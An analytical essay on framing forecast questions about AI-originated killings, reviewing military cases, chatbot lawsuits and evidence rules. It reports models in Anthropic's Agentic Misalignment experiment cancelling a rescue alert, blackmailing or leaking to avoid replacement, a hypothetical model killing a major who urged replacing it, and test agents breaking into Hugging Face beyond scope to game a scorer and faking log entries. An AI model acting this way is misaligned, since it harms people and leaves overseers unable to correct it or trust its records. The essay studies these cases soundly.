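No AI-originated killing by a military system has been publicly established. In several famous cases, it isn't even clear that a machine chose the victim.

**Libya, 2020.** In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces retreating from Tripoli had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel wrote that these autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to the operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or attacked in its autonomous mode, though many news outlets took the report as describing the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. Even if a Kargu-2 did kill someone in its autonomous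 mode, commanders had sent the drones to attack enemy forces, so the task was assigned.

**Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, 2020.** Iran's leading nuclear scientist died near Tehran in November 2020 when a machine gun on a parked pickup truck fired at his car. Iranian officials said the gun used artificial intelligence to recognise his face. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that an Israeli sniper fired it by satellite link from outside Iran, and that software corrected for the signal delay, the recoil and the car's movement. If this is right, humans chose the victim and the moment, and the AI helped aim the gun. The gun would be more autonomous in the Iranian version, but humans would still have chosen the victim.

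**Israel's targeting software, from 2023.** In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that analysts cross-reference. The dispute matters a great deal for judging the army's conduct but hardly affects the second test, because on both accounts humans wanted militants dead and ordered the strikes. Anyone killed after being listed by mistake died because nobody caught the misidentification.

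An anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise in South Africa in 2007. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) attributes this to a possible software failure that made the gun swing wildly and fire dozens of rounds in less than a second. Other accounts blame a mechanical fault. The gun did not act in order to kill anyone in either version, so the deaths were the result of a malfunction. This case therefore doesn't support Schneier and Ottenheimer's concern that robots are already moving from accidental killing to "deciding" to kill.

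**Ukraine, to 2026.** The best-documented use of AI in attacks is guiding small drones in the last stretch of their flight. A pilot picks a vehicle or a soldier on a screen, and software steers the drone to it after jamming has cut the radio link. A human has chosen the target, so under the US directive such a drone is at most semi-autonomous. There are also claims about drones that find their own targets. In 2023, the makers of the Saker Scout said that it had carried out some attacks without a human operator, but no outsider confirmed a particular death. As of November 2026, Anews still notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in individual attacks. If such an attack did kill a soldier, Ukraine had assigned the drone to kill enemy soldiers.

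**The simulated drone, 2023.** The clearest example of an AI-originated killing by a weapon is hypothetical. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused permission to strike, and the drone killed him because he was keeping it from its goal. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used. Hamilton later said he had misspoken, this was a "thought experiment", and the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

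Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning behind the story. If each site is worth 10 points and the operator will veto three of the ten sites, killing him gains the drone 30 points. If killing him carries a 50-point penalty, the drone does better to leave him alone, but it can still gain 30 points without penalty by destroying the tower. In the first version, the drone kills the operator to gain points and nobody asked it to, so a real death of this kind would pass both tests. In the second version, nobody needs to die. Hamilton's story is evidence that an experienced officer found this outcome plausible, but it doesn't show how often it occurs.

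### The weapons questions and their forecasts

Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* stood at 38%, with a range of 25% to 64%, among 124 forecasters. On 22 December 2024, it was closed and awaiting resolution. The headline specifies the type of weapon but not whether a person or the system decided to kill. Someone normally orders an assassination because they want a particular person dead, so any killing that resolved the question as yes would almost certainly be an assigned killing. The wide range may partly reflect different views of what "autonomous" means. A forecaster who accepted the Iranian account of the Fakhrizadeh killing could have thought something very similar had already happened.

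*Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, a Metaculus question by Wombat, asks about deaths by 2035. "Slaughterbots" comes from a 2017 short film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people by their faces. In November 2024, the median forecast from 53 forecasters was 68% and the mean was 62.7%. The headline probably rules out faults, since a slaughterbot is a machine for killing people, but it leaves out the second test. If a terrorist group or a government released such drones on a crowd, the aim would be entirely human. The 68% is therefore mainly a forecast of whether people who want to kill will get hold of the weapons. Excluding military conflict doesn't help, because a massacre outside war can still result from human aims rather than an AI's.

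The third question, from Metaculus in 2025, is about when a G-20 country will have lethal AI weapons in service that are "fully-autonomous, no human-in-the-loop". Neither test applies, because the event is the fielding of a weapon and doesn't require a death. On 14 November 2025, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was May 2031. The middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to July 2037, with 7.4% on dates after January 2050. The headline's phrase "no human-in-the-loop" is loose, because it also fits weapons with a human *on* the loop, such as the guns navies have had for decades that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically while a sailor watches. Whether these count depends on what "lethal" and "AI" mean. The forecasters evidently had something newer in mind, since their median was 2031.

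The most detailed of the four questions is the Manifold market on the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027, which stood at 11% with five traders on 24 March 2026. To resolve yes, credible reporting has to confirm such a strike on a human target by the end of 31 December 2026. The detailed criteria are these:

- The AI must identify the target and start the strike itself, but a strike still counts if a human was monitoring and didn't intervene in time.
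- The system must have a transformer-based or multimodal architecture capable of semantic reasoning. If the architecture is secret, the reports must describe it in such terms.
- Confirmation must come from a national defence ministry, a recognised international body, or investigative reporting by at least two major news organisations.
- Standard computer vision, preprogrammed coordinates and simple homing on heat, radar or GPS don't count. Neither do systems that only recommend targets, or bugs and unintended targeting "not driven by the AI's core generative logic".

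The market's exclusion of accidents partly applies the first test. The market does not apply the second, so an ordinary assigned killing would count. The answer depends on the system's architecture. If a drone with standard image recognition chose and killed a soldier, the answer would stay no, but the same attack by a drone with a language model on board would make it yes. This is reasonable for a question about the spread of generative AI, but it does not help predict whether AI will turn on people.

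The market lists the UN group of experts on autonomous weapons as an example of an international body that could provide confirmation. This is also an odd choice, because the group spent three years negotiating definitions and limits and doesn't investigate strikes. The phrase "human target" is unclear too, because a drone that attacks a tank may kill four people without targeting any of them.

### Commercial models in military hands

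A general-purpose language model becomes part of a military system once an army uses it in an operation where lethal force is authorised, whoever built it. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced what it called an interoperable network of AI agents to get information to commanders faster, and said human judgment would stay at the centre of targeting.

Courts are now deciding how far the developer may restrict such uses. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The majority accepted the government's concern about "overly constrained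 AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In August, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation, made under a different law, as unlawful retaliation.

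Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is mostly a concern about misidentification and faults. The government fears another kind of unreliability, that a model will refuse to work. Suppose a model refuses to direct fire at an approaching column, and the soldiers it was supporting die. If it refused because its developer had trained it to stay out of lethal decisions, it would have refused even if the soldiers had been safe. Their deaths are therefore side-effect deaths, though the Pentagon would have good reason to be angry.

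The developer's terms of use don't affect the second test. If an officer breaks a contract by putting a commercial model in charge of a drone and sends it to kill enemy soldiers, a human has still asked for the deaths. A question about killings "not authorised by the developer" would count this strike, so forecasters would be predicting breaches of contract. The dispute matters to the Manifold market because a developer's refusal could delay the first strike by a generative model. But an army can run an openly available model without asking anybody, so the effect may be small.

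A commercial model used by an army can still kill someone it wasn't assigned to kill. Suppose an army uses a model to schedule helicopters for its wounded, and a major who has recommended replacing the model is shot. The model sends his helicopter to the wrong valley so that he dies before his recommendation goes through. The army had authorised lethal force only against the enemy, so the decision to kill him was the model's own, as it was when the office agent killed the executive. A question that excludes "military uses of AI" would fail to count his death.

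## Applying the tests to commercial systems

When a weapon kills a soldier, it is reasonable to presume that a human wanted someone dead, because a commander sent the weapon out to kill. Nobody has authorised a delivery van, a chatbot or an office agent to kill, so if one of these commercial systems intends a death, the aim was presumably its own unless a user or an intruder asked for it.

> If a commercial system intended a death, the killing is AI-originated unless the records show that a human asked for it.

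This makes the second test fairly easy to apply. The first is much harder, because nearly all deaths that involve commercial systems are accidents, so even a good method of spotting intent will mostly produce false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that commercial systems are involved in 1,000 deaths and intended one of them. A reviewer recognises an intended death 90% of the time and wrongly sees intent in 2% of the accidents. On average she will flag about 21 deaths, about 20 of them accidents, so a flagged death has only about a 4% chance of being intended. A suspicious-looking log is therefore not enough to establish intent.

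### Cars, robots and waiting lists

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is one of the most closely investigated deaths involving a self-driving car. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night when an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel hit her at 39 miles per hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done.

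The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency reaction, to avoid braking hard at false alarms. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

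The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing one. Those findings matter for blame but not for the first test, which compares what the car did with what it would have done on an empty road. The car would have driven on at about the same speed, so Herzberg's death played no part in why it acted. A question about intended deaths excludes this case whether the crash was a malfunction or a side effect of a system that worked as Uber had designed it.

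A car that can't avoid a crash and must "decide" whom to hit is a harder case. Tuovinen's survey of incidents and academic literature found several papers on this problem. Suppose a car swerves away from five people and kills one. The software selected who died, but the death is still a side effect, because the car would have swerved even more readily if the other lane had been empty.

Descriptions of robot accidents can make them sound like murders. In 1981 a robot at a Kawasaki plant killed Kenji Urada, a worker who had gone to inspect it. Schneier and Ottenheimer say that the robot was malfunctioning and that Urada was in its path. A factory robot of that period repeated programmed movements and almost certainly had no representation of a worker or a threat, so it would have moved the same way with nobody there. But Schneier and Ottenheimer also quote the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy,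 who wrote that the robot determined "the most efficient way to eliminate the threat" was to push Urada into an adjacent machine. If that were literally true, the push would have been a means to the robot's goal, and the case might pass both tests. A resolver who relied on Hallevy's sentence would date the first AI-originated killing to 1981.

Accidents of this kind are common enough to make up most of the deaths that a loosely worded question would cover. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and more than 40 deaths by 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot was implicated.

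Some of Tuovinen's incidents involve software that allocates care, such as a system that ranks patients for liver transplants. The system might predict that a patient near the bottom of the list will die, and rank him there anyway. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who did this might be causing the death knowingly. But if a second liver became available, the system would offer it to him, which an agent that wanted him dead would not do.

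### Chatbots in court

Unlike car crashes, lawsuits over chatbots give a resolver a written record of the conversation between the system and the victim or killer. The claims in these lawsuits are still allegations, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disputes several of them.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The parents' claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to a summary by Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that sues AI companies. They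 could win on any of these claims without showing that ChatGPT had aims.

A suit from October 2026 comes closer to meeting the second test. It concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the claim that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations about death. If so, the chatbot raised the subject, but that is different from acting in order to bring about his death. The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT is designed to maximise engagement. If engagement was its goal here, his death worked against that goal by ending the conversation.

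Another family blames ChatGPT for the February 2026 death of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family alleges that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her medication and urged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, but it had not yet answered in court.

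The alleged secrecy has at least two possible explanations. An agent trying to kill her would keep her doctors out of it, but so would an overly agreeable chatbot, as critics had described GPT-4o, if she had already decided to stop taking the drug. Investigators could rerun the conversation with one change, in which she says she would prefer to stay on the drug. If the model then supports that choice, it was probably following her wishes in the original conversation.

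The same explanation may fit a lawsuit that Edelson PC calls the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions over several months and validated his belief that she was a threat to him. Even if a jury accepts all of this, it describes a system that agreed with a delusional man. The chatbot would pass the first test only if it did so in order to get Adams killed.

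Two other suits involve a person who allegedly already meant to kill. The widow of a man who died in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT enabled the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is about what the company knew, but the first test has a similar condition, because a chatbot with no information about a planned shooting can't have intended the deaths.

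In the other case, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to poison him. He survived, and prosecutors dropped the attempted murder charge against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence. OpenAI told CBS News that it had banned the user and given information to law enforcement (*Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him*). If she asked for help with a poisoning, as Gates alleges, the aim was hers. But he also alleges that the chatbot "invented new reasons for her to fear her husband". If a similar case were fatal, a resolver would have to read the logs from the beginning to find out whether the idea of killing the husband came before or after the invented reasons.

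None of these suits appears to have established in court that ChatGPT caused a death. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by Soelberg's estate, but the dispute was over whether that suit could proceed alongside one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that in November the families there still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible at all.

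Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A question that resolves yes when "a court finds an AI system responsible for a death" would therefore be a forecast about product liability and consumer law.

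### The executive in the server room

The office agent in the earlier examples closely resembles the models in *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies. Salib (2025) describes the experiment in detail from a law professor's point of view in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*.

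Each model was told that it worked for a company as an autonomous email agent. It could read the company's emails, send messages and run commands. In most versions it also had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. It could learn from the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it.

In the lethal version, the model also monitored the company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it classified as unimportant. Kyle was stuck in a server room that was running out of oxygen, which set off an automatic call to the emergency services. The call had to pass through the model. If the model cancelled the call, Kyle would die and so could not replace the model.

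On average, the models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Two other scenarios tested whether models would blackmail Kyle or leak company secrets.

| Scenario | Lowest rate that Salib reports | Highest rate that Salib reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the alert | 0% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 94% (DeepSeek-R1) |
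| Blackmailing the executive, five models | 79% | 96% (Claude Opus 4) |
| Leaking secrets to a competitor | 4% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 99% to 100% (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Gemini models) |

The precision of these rates depends on the number of runs. Anthropic's control tests, in which the model faced no threat, seem to have used 100 runs each. If the lethal scenario also used 100 runs per model, the 65% rate for Claude Opus 4 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could still have a true rate of up to about 3%.

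In some versions of the experiment, the models had no explicit goal and learned only that a better system with the same goals would replace them, but they still showed high rates of all three kinds of misbehaviour. Whether they believed they were in a test mattered more. When the researchers told them to consider this possibility, the models misbehaved less in the runs where they suspected a test.

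In some versions of the blackmail scenario, the researchers also narrowed the models' options by including emails in which colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib concedes that without those emails many models would have tried persuasion before blackmail, so the rates don't predict how often an ordinary office agent will blackmail its manager.

### What the simulated killing establishes

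The experiment easily passes the second test, because nobody asked the models to kill Kyle, and a goal such as promoting American industry is not a request for a death. Salib points out that an earlier experiment told models to pursue their goal at all costs, but this one never told them how to rank the goal against anything else.

The models' written reasoning is suggestive evidence on the first test. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that stopping the alert was severe but "guarantees the executive cannot execute the wipe". Salib thinks any court would find intent if a human extortionist reasoned similarly, although he accepts that a chain of thought may not reflect what drives a model. He puts more weight on the control tests. Without a threat of replacement, the models didn't blackmail anyone, and only one run in a hundred, by Llama 4 Maverick, leaked secrets.

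Those controls are good evidence about blackmail and leaks, but they don't show what the models would do with an emergency alert if Kyle had no plans to replace them. If a model cancelled the alert just as often in that case, the cancellations would show carelessness rather than a decision to kill. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning makes this unlikely for that model, but the best evidence would come from the reruns described earlier, one with the threat removed and another with Kyle certain to die.

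The most common criticism is that the scenario is artificial. The programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal scenario "particularly contrived", though he notes that most of the models used the tool. Anthropic itself raised the possibility that models can tell when a scenario is fake, and Salib thinks this is especially likely for the server room scenario. Fox 5 New York's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* adds that nobody knows whether models would act the same way in real deployments with human oversight.

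Salib replies that models behave better when they suspect a test, so real rates might be higher than simulated ones. This is a fair point about how a model would behave if it really found itself in Kyle's server room, but it doesn't help much with how often that situation will arise, and a forecaster needs both numbers. Suppose companies run a million agents that could block a rescue, and each agent has a one in ten million chance per year of monitoring someone who is both in mortal danger and about to replace it. If the agents kill in 60% of such situations, the expected number of killings is 1,000,000 × 0.0000001 × 0.6, or 0.06 a year. If better training reduces the 60% to 1%, the expected number falls to 0.001. The experiment provides a rough estimate of that percentage for 2025 models, but it doesn't measure how often agents will face the situation.

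However the rates turn out, a simulated death can't resolve a question about deaths, because nobody has died. If it could, the question would have been settled in June 2025, and the answer would depend on how many such experiments researchers chose to run. A separate question can use simulations as its subject:

> Before 31 December 2028, will an independent evaluator report that a publicly available model blocked a simulated rescue in at least 10 of 100 runs of a previously unpublished scenario where no human asked for a death?

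This would measure whether models are still willing to kill when they have a reason to, which is close to what many readers want to know. But the forecast probability would also depend on whether anyone runs such a test and publishes the result.

Simulations also make real deaths harder to classify. Suppose an office agent cancels a real alert because it thinks it is in another experiment. Under the formal definitions, it didn't intend a real death, just as it wouldn't have if it had thought the alert was a drill. Yet it was willing to do what would kill a real person. A question writer who wants to count this death can specify that a system's belief that it was in a test doesn't matter if it acted to bring about the death inside the supposed test.

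### Results on 2026 models

Newer models seem to do better on the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios in June 2026 with the original prompt template and tools. In the espionage scenario, every model clearly refused to leak the secrets. In the blackmail scenario, a length limit cut off some answers, but their reasoning was also heading toward a refusal.

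This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the scenarios had been public for a year. A model may refuse because its developer trained it on similar stories, or because it recognises this one. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. That paper did not include the alert, and there appears to be no published rerun of the lethal scenario on 2026 models. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) reports simulated crew deaths with 2026 models, but an attacker had planted the lethal aim, so those deaths fail the second test.

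### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody was hurt, but the target was real, and the case shows how investigators examine the motives of AI systems.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for six days. They took no payment from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

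The agents' main aim was to pass a test. OpenAI had given them tasks from a hacking benchmark, many of which were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The investigators had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The tools found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Understanding the scorer was the primary motive for about 60. This interest came partly from a mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating.

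No human had asked for the attack. The instructions allowed only one specific way of solving each task, and one agent noted that the user "only authorizes target server". Of the 100 agents, 25 were acting partly on assignments from other agents, but an instruction from an AI system doesn't count as a human request. The aim to break in therefore came from the agents, as the second test requires.

The first test would give a different answer if the intrusion had disabled a service that a hospital relied on and a patient had died. The agents were trying to get information about a scorer and would have acted the same way if the patient had been safe, so the death would have been a side effect of a serious act of misalignment. A question about AI-originated killings should exclude it, but a writer who cares about any death from unauthorised AI activity may prefer a wider question.

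The investigators found that agents often knew the attack was out of scope and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent did veto a plan to email a real researcher, though, because it considered this social engineering, and another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines. The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done anything worse, so we can't infer from it how such agents would treat a human life.

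The records were unusually good. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought and about 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Their conclusions still have several limits:

- They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material. The same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.
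- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests, meant to help fool the scorer and not humans, but subtler ones could have escaped them.
- They could not run experiments on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents.
- OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say that it removed nothing important without their noting it.

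The faked entries are the most worrying of these for a question about killing. If an agent can alter the log of its own actions, a log with no sign of a plan is weak evidence that there was no plan, so a resolver should first find out whether the agent could have edited the log.

### Whether an AI-originated killing is on record

No documented death up to December 2026 is known to meet both tests, but nobody seems to have searched thoroughly for one. The closest thing to a search is Tuovinen's survey, which relied mainly on keywords such as "death", "kill", "murder" and "suicide", and one person sorted the results. Tuovinen does not regard it as exhaustive and was not looking for killings that an AI system originated. The survey dates from 2025, so for 2026 the finding is based on news reports, lawsuits and a few investigations.

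The absence of a known case is good evidence that such killings are not common, but much weaker evidence that there has never been one, because incident databases depend on somebody suspecting the AI. Suppose an office agent had cancelled a real alert last year and someone had died. The company's records would show that an alert was closed, and the emergency services would have no record of a call. Unless someone asked why the agent had closed the alert, the coroner would probably call the death an accident, and a search for killings by AI would not find it.

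## Setting the evidence, the deadline and the resolver

A forecast question about AI-originated killing can resolve yes only if somebody finds out about a killing, proves what happened and convinces the resolver in time. If nobody suspects the AI, the question resolves no, however carefully its author defined the killing. The rules on evidence, dates and judging can therefore change the right forecast more than most disagreements about AI would.

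### Which sources count

| Source | What it records about the system's intention | What it records about human instructions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Little, unless someone's liability depends on it | Often a lot, because lawyers can demand messages and prompts | Cases that settle or never reach a court |
| Official accident investigation | What the system detected and did | How operators and engineers set the system up | Motives, and most deaths outside transport and industry |
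| Developer's incident report | Whatever the developer chooses to write | Prompts, if the developer includes them | Anything the developer overlooks or prefers to hide |
| Incident database | What news stories claimed | What news stories claimed | Deaths that nobody linked to AI |
| Press report | Leaked logs and experts' opinions | Leaked orders and interviews | Secret evidence and, in early stories, corrections |

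A court judgment may not establish why an AI system killed someone, because courts decide what people and companies did wrong. An AI system can't be a defendant, so a judge has no reason to ask why it acted unless the answer affects somebody's liability. Criminal trials are more useful for finding out who wanted the death. If prosecutors charge a man with telling an agent to kill his wife, they have to produce the messages. But an acquittal wouldn't show that the agent acted on its own, because the jury may have doubted that he wrote them.

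Incident databases are much faster, but they mostly repeat what others have reported. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and held about 1,000 incidents when Tuovinen searched it. The AIAAIC Repository is similar but also covers incidents without AI. The OECD's monitor uses AI to sort news articles and labels some of the incidents "death". The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, so the system's aims and instructions don't matter. A question that resolves yes when the monitor lists a death would be a forecast of fatal accidents that reach the news.

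An entry in an incident database may not establish that AI was involved. Tuovinen found the AI's role unclear in some of the incidents involving welfare, police and care systems. The databases are useful for finding candidate deaths, but a resolver needs other evidence to classify each one.

Letting a single source settle the question is also risky. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post on prediction markets, describes a Polymarket question about whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The rules relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map changed to falsely show the town as captured, and Polymarket resolved the question yes. The institute then called the change "unapproved" and fired a staff member. A question about AI killings should require two independent sources, at least one of which has directly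 examined logs, orders or witnesses.

### Reports that the law requires

Several new laws require companies to report deaths and other serious incidents to a government office. These reports could contain the best evidence, because the companies hold the logs, but the public will see very little of them.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
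| How soon | Within 10 days of learning of a death | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services (for an imminent risk, a suitable authority such as the police) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services (for an imminent risk, a suitable authority such as the police) |
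| When the duty starts | December 2027 or August 2028 | Already in force | 1 January 2027 |
| What the public sees | Nothing that the article on reporting guarantees | A yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary from January 2028 |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires a report when an incident or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to a death. The national authority must pass the report on to the European Commission, but the article doesn't require anyone to publish it. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under existing product legislation. Stand-alone systems already on the market by the 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies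 them later. An office agent not built for emergencies may not count as high-risk at all.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an incident as the cause of a death if the harm, in its concrete form, would probably not have occurred without the incident. One of its examples is a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The test does not cover the system's reasons, so an authority could receive hundreds of correct reports without learning whether any of the deaths was deliberate.

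The duty to investigate is the more useful part of Article 73 for a resolver. The provider must investigate without delay and, until it has told the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance counts changing log files and disabling monitoring tools as such alterations. Even if the report stays secret, this rule makes the logs more likely to survive until a court or a journalist asks for them.

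On California's reporting form, developers provide the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether they were using the model internally, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. A developer could fill this in truthfully without explaining why the model acted. The state's public records law doesn't apply to the reports. The state's yearly summary must be anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or public safety. CalMatters (2025) notes that the summary may still clarify how far models act without human direction. But a resolver would learn almost nothing from a line saying that one incident in 2027 involved a death.

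New York's law sets a stricter deadline of 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. These reports are also exempt from disclosure.

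A question writer should accept any of these reports if it becomes public through a leak, a lawsuit or a legislative hearing, but shouldn't require one, since that would make the answer depend largely on how well a government office keeps secrets.

### How much proof to require

In most civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which has no agreed numerical value. A forecast question should state its standard of proof as a number and apply it to the whole conclusion.

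To rule that an AI system originated a killing, a resolver has to accept that the system's action caused the death, that the system intended it and that no human asked for it. Suppose she thinks these three claims are independent and each is 60% likely. Each is more likely than not, but the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If the question requires 75% confidence in the conclusion and the claims are equally likely, she needs about 91% confidence in each.

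She also has to remember how rare such killings are. In the earlier example with 1,000 deaths, a flagged death had only a 4% chance of being intended, even after a reviewer found it suspicious. If investigators rerun the case and get a result that is 100 times as likely from a system that intended the death as from one that didn't, the chance rises to about 82%, provided the rerun is independent of what made the reviewer suspicious. If the result is only 10 times as likely, the chance rises to 31%. One suspicious log will therefore rarely be enough without a second good piece of evidence of a different kind.

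The evidence may be secret, lost or held by the company under suspicion. Even an accurate log can mislead. Tuovinen mentions a suspicion that some cars switch off their self-driving software just before a crash, to shift the blame away from the manufacturer. If that is true, the log will correctly show that the software was off at impact. The criteria should therefore cover what the system did in the period before the death, not only who was in control when it happened.

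It is tempting to presume the worst about a company that can't produce its logs. But companies delete old data routinely, and armies keep nearly all of theirs secret, so a presumption of guilt would turn ordinary accidents and strikes into AI-originated killings. If missing logs always mean no, on the other hand, deleting them becomes a good strategy. Annulment would be worse still, because whoever holds the logs could cancel the question by withholding them. A reasonable compromise is this:

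Missing or secret logs prove nothing by themselves. If the party that held the logs destroyed them after the death or refused an independent review, the resolver should disregard that party's account and decide on the remaining evidence.

A company can allow an independent review without making its logs public, by letting outsiders read them and publish their findings, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. If nobody has met the standard of proof by the deadline, the question should resolve no. Since a killing could have happened without being proven, the question's headline should be about whether one will be shown to have happened.

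### Two deadlines

Most questions set only a deadline for the event. A question about killings also needs a later deadline for the evidence to become public. The US safety board published its report on the Uber crash in November 2019, 20 months after the crash killed Elaine Herzberg. The United Nations report on the Libyan drones appeared about a year after the attack.

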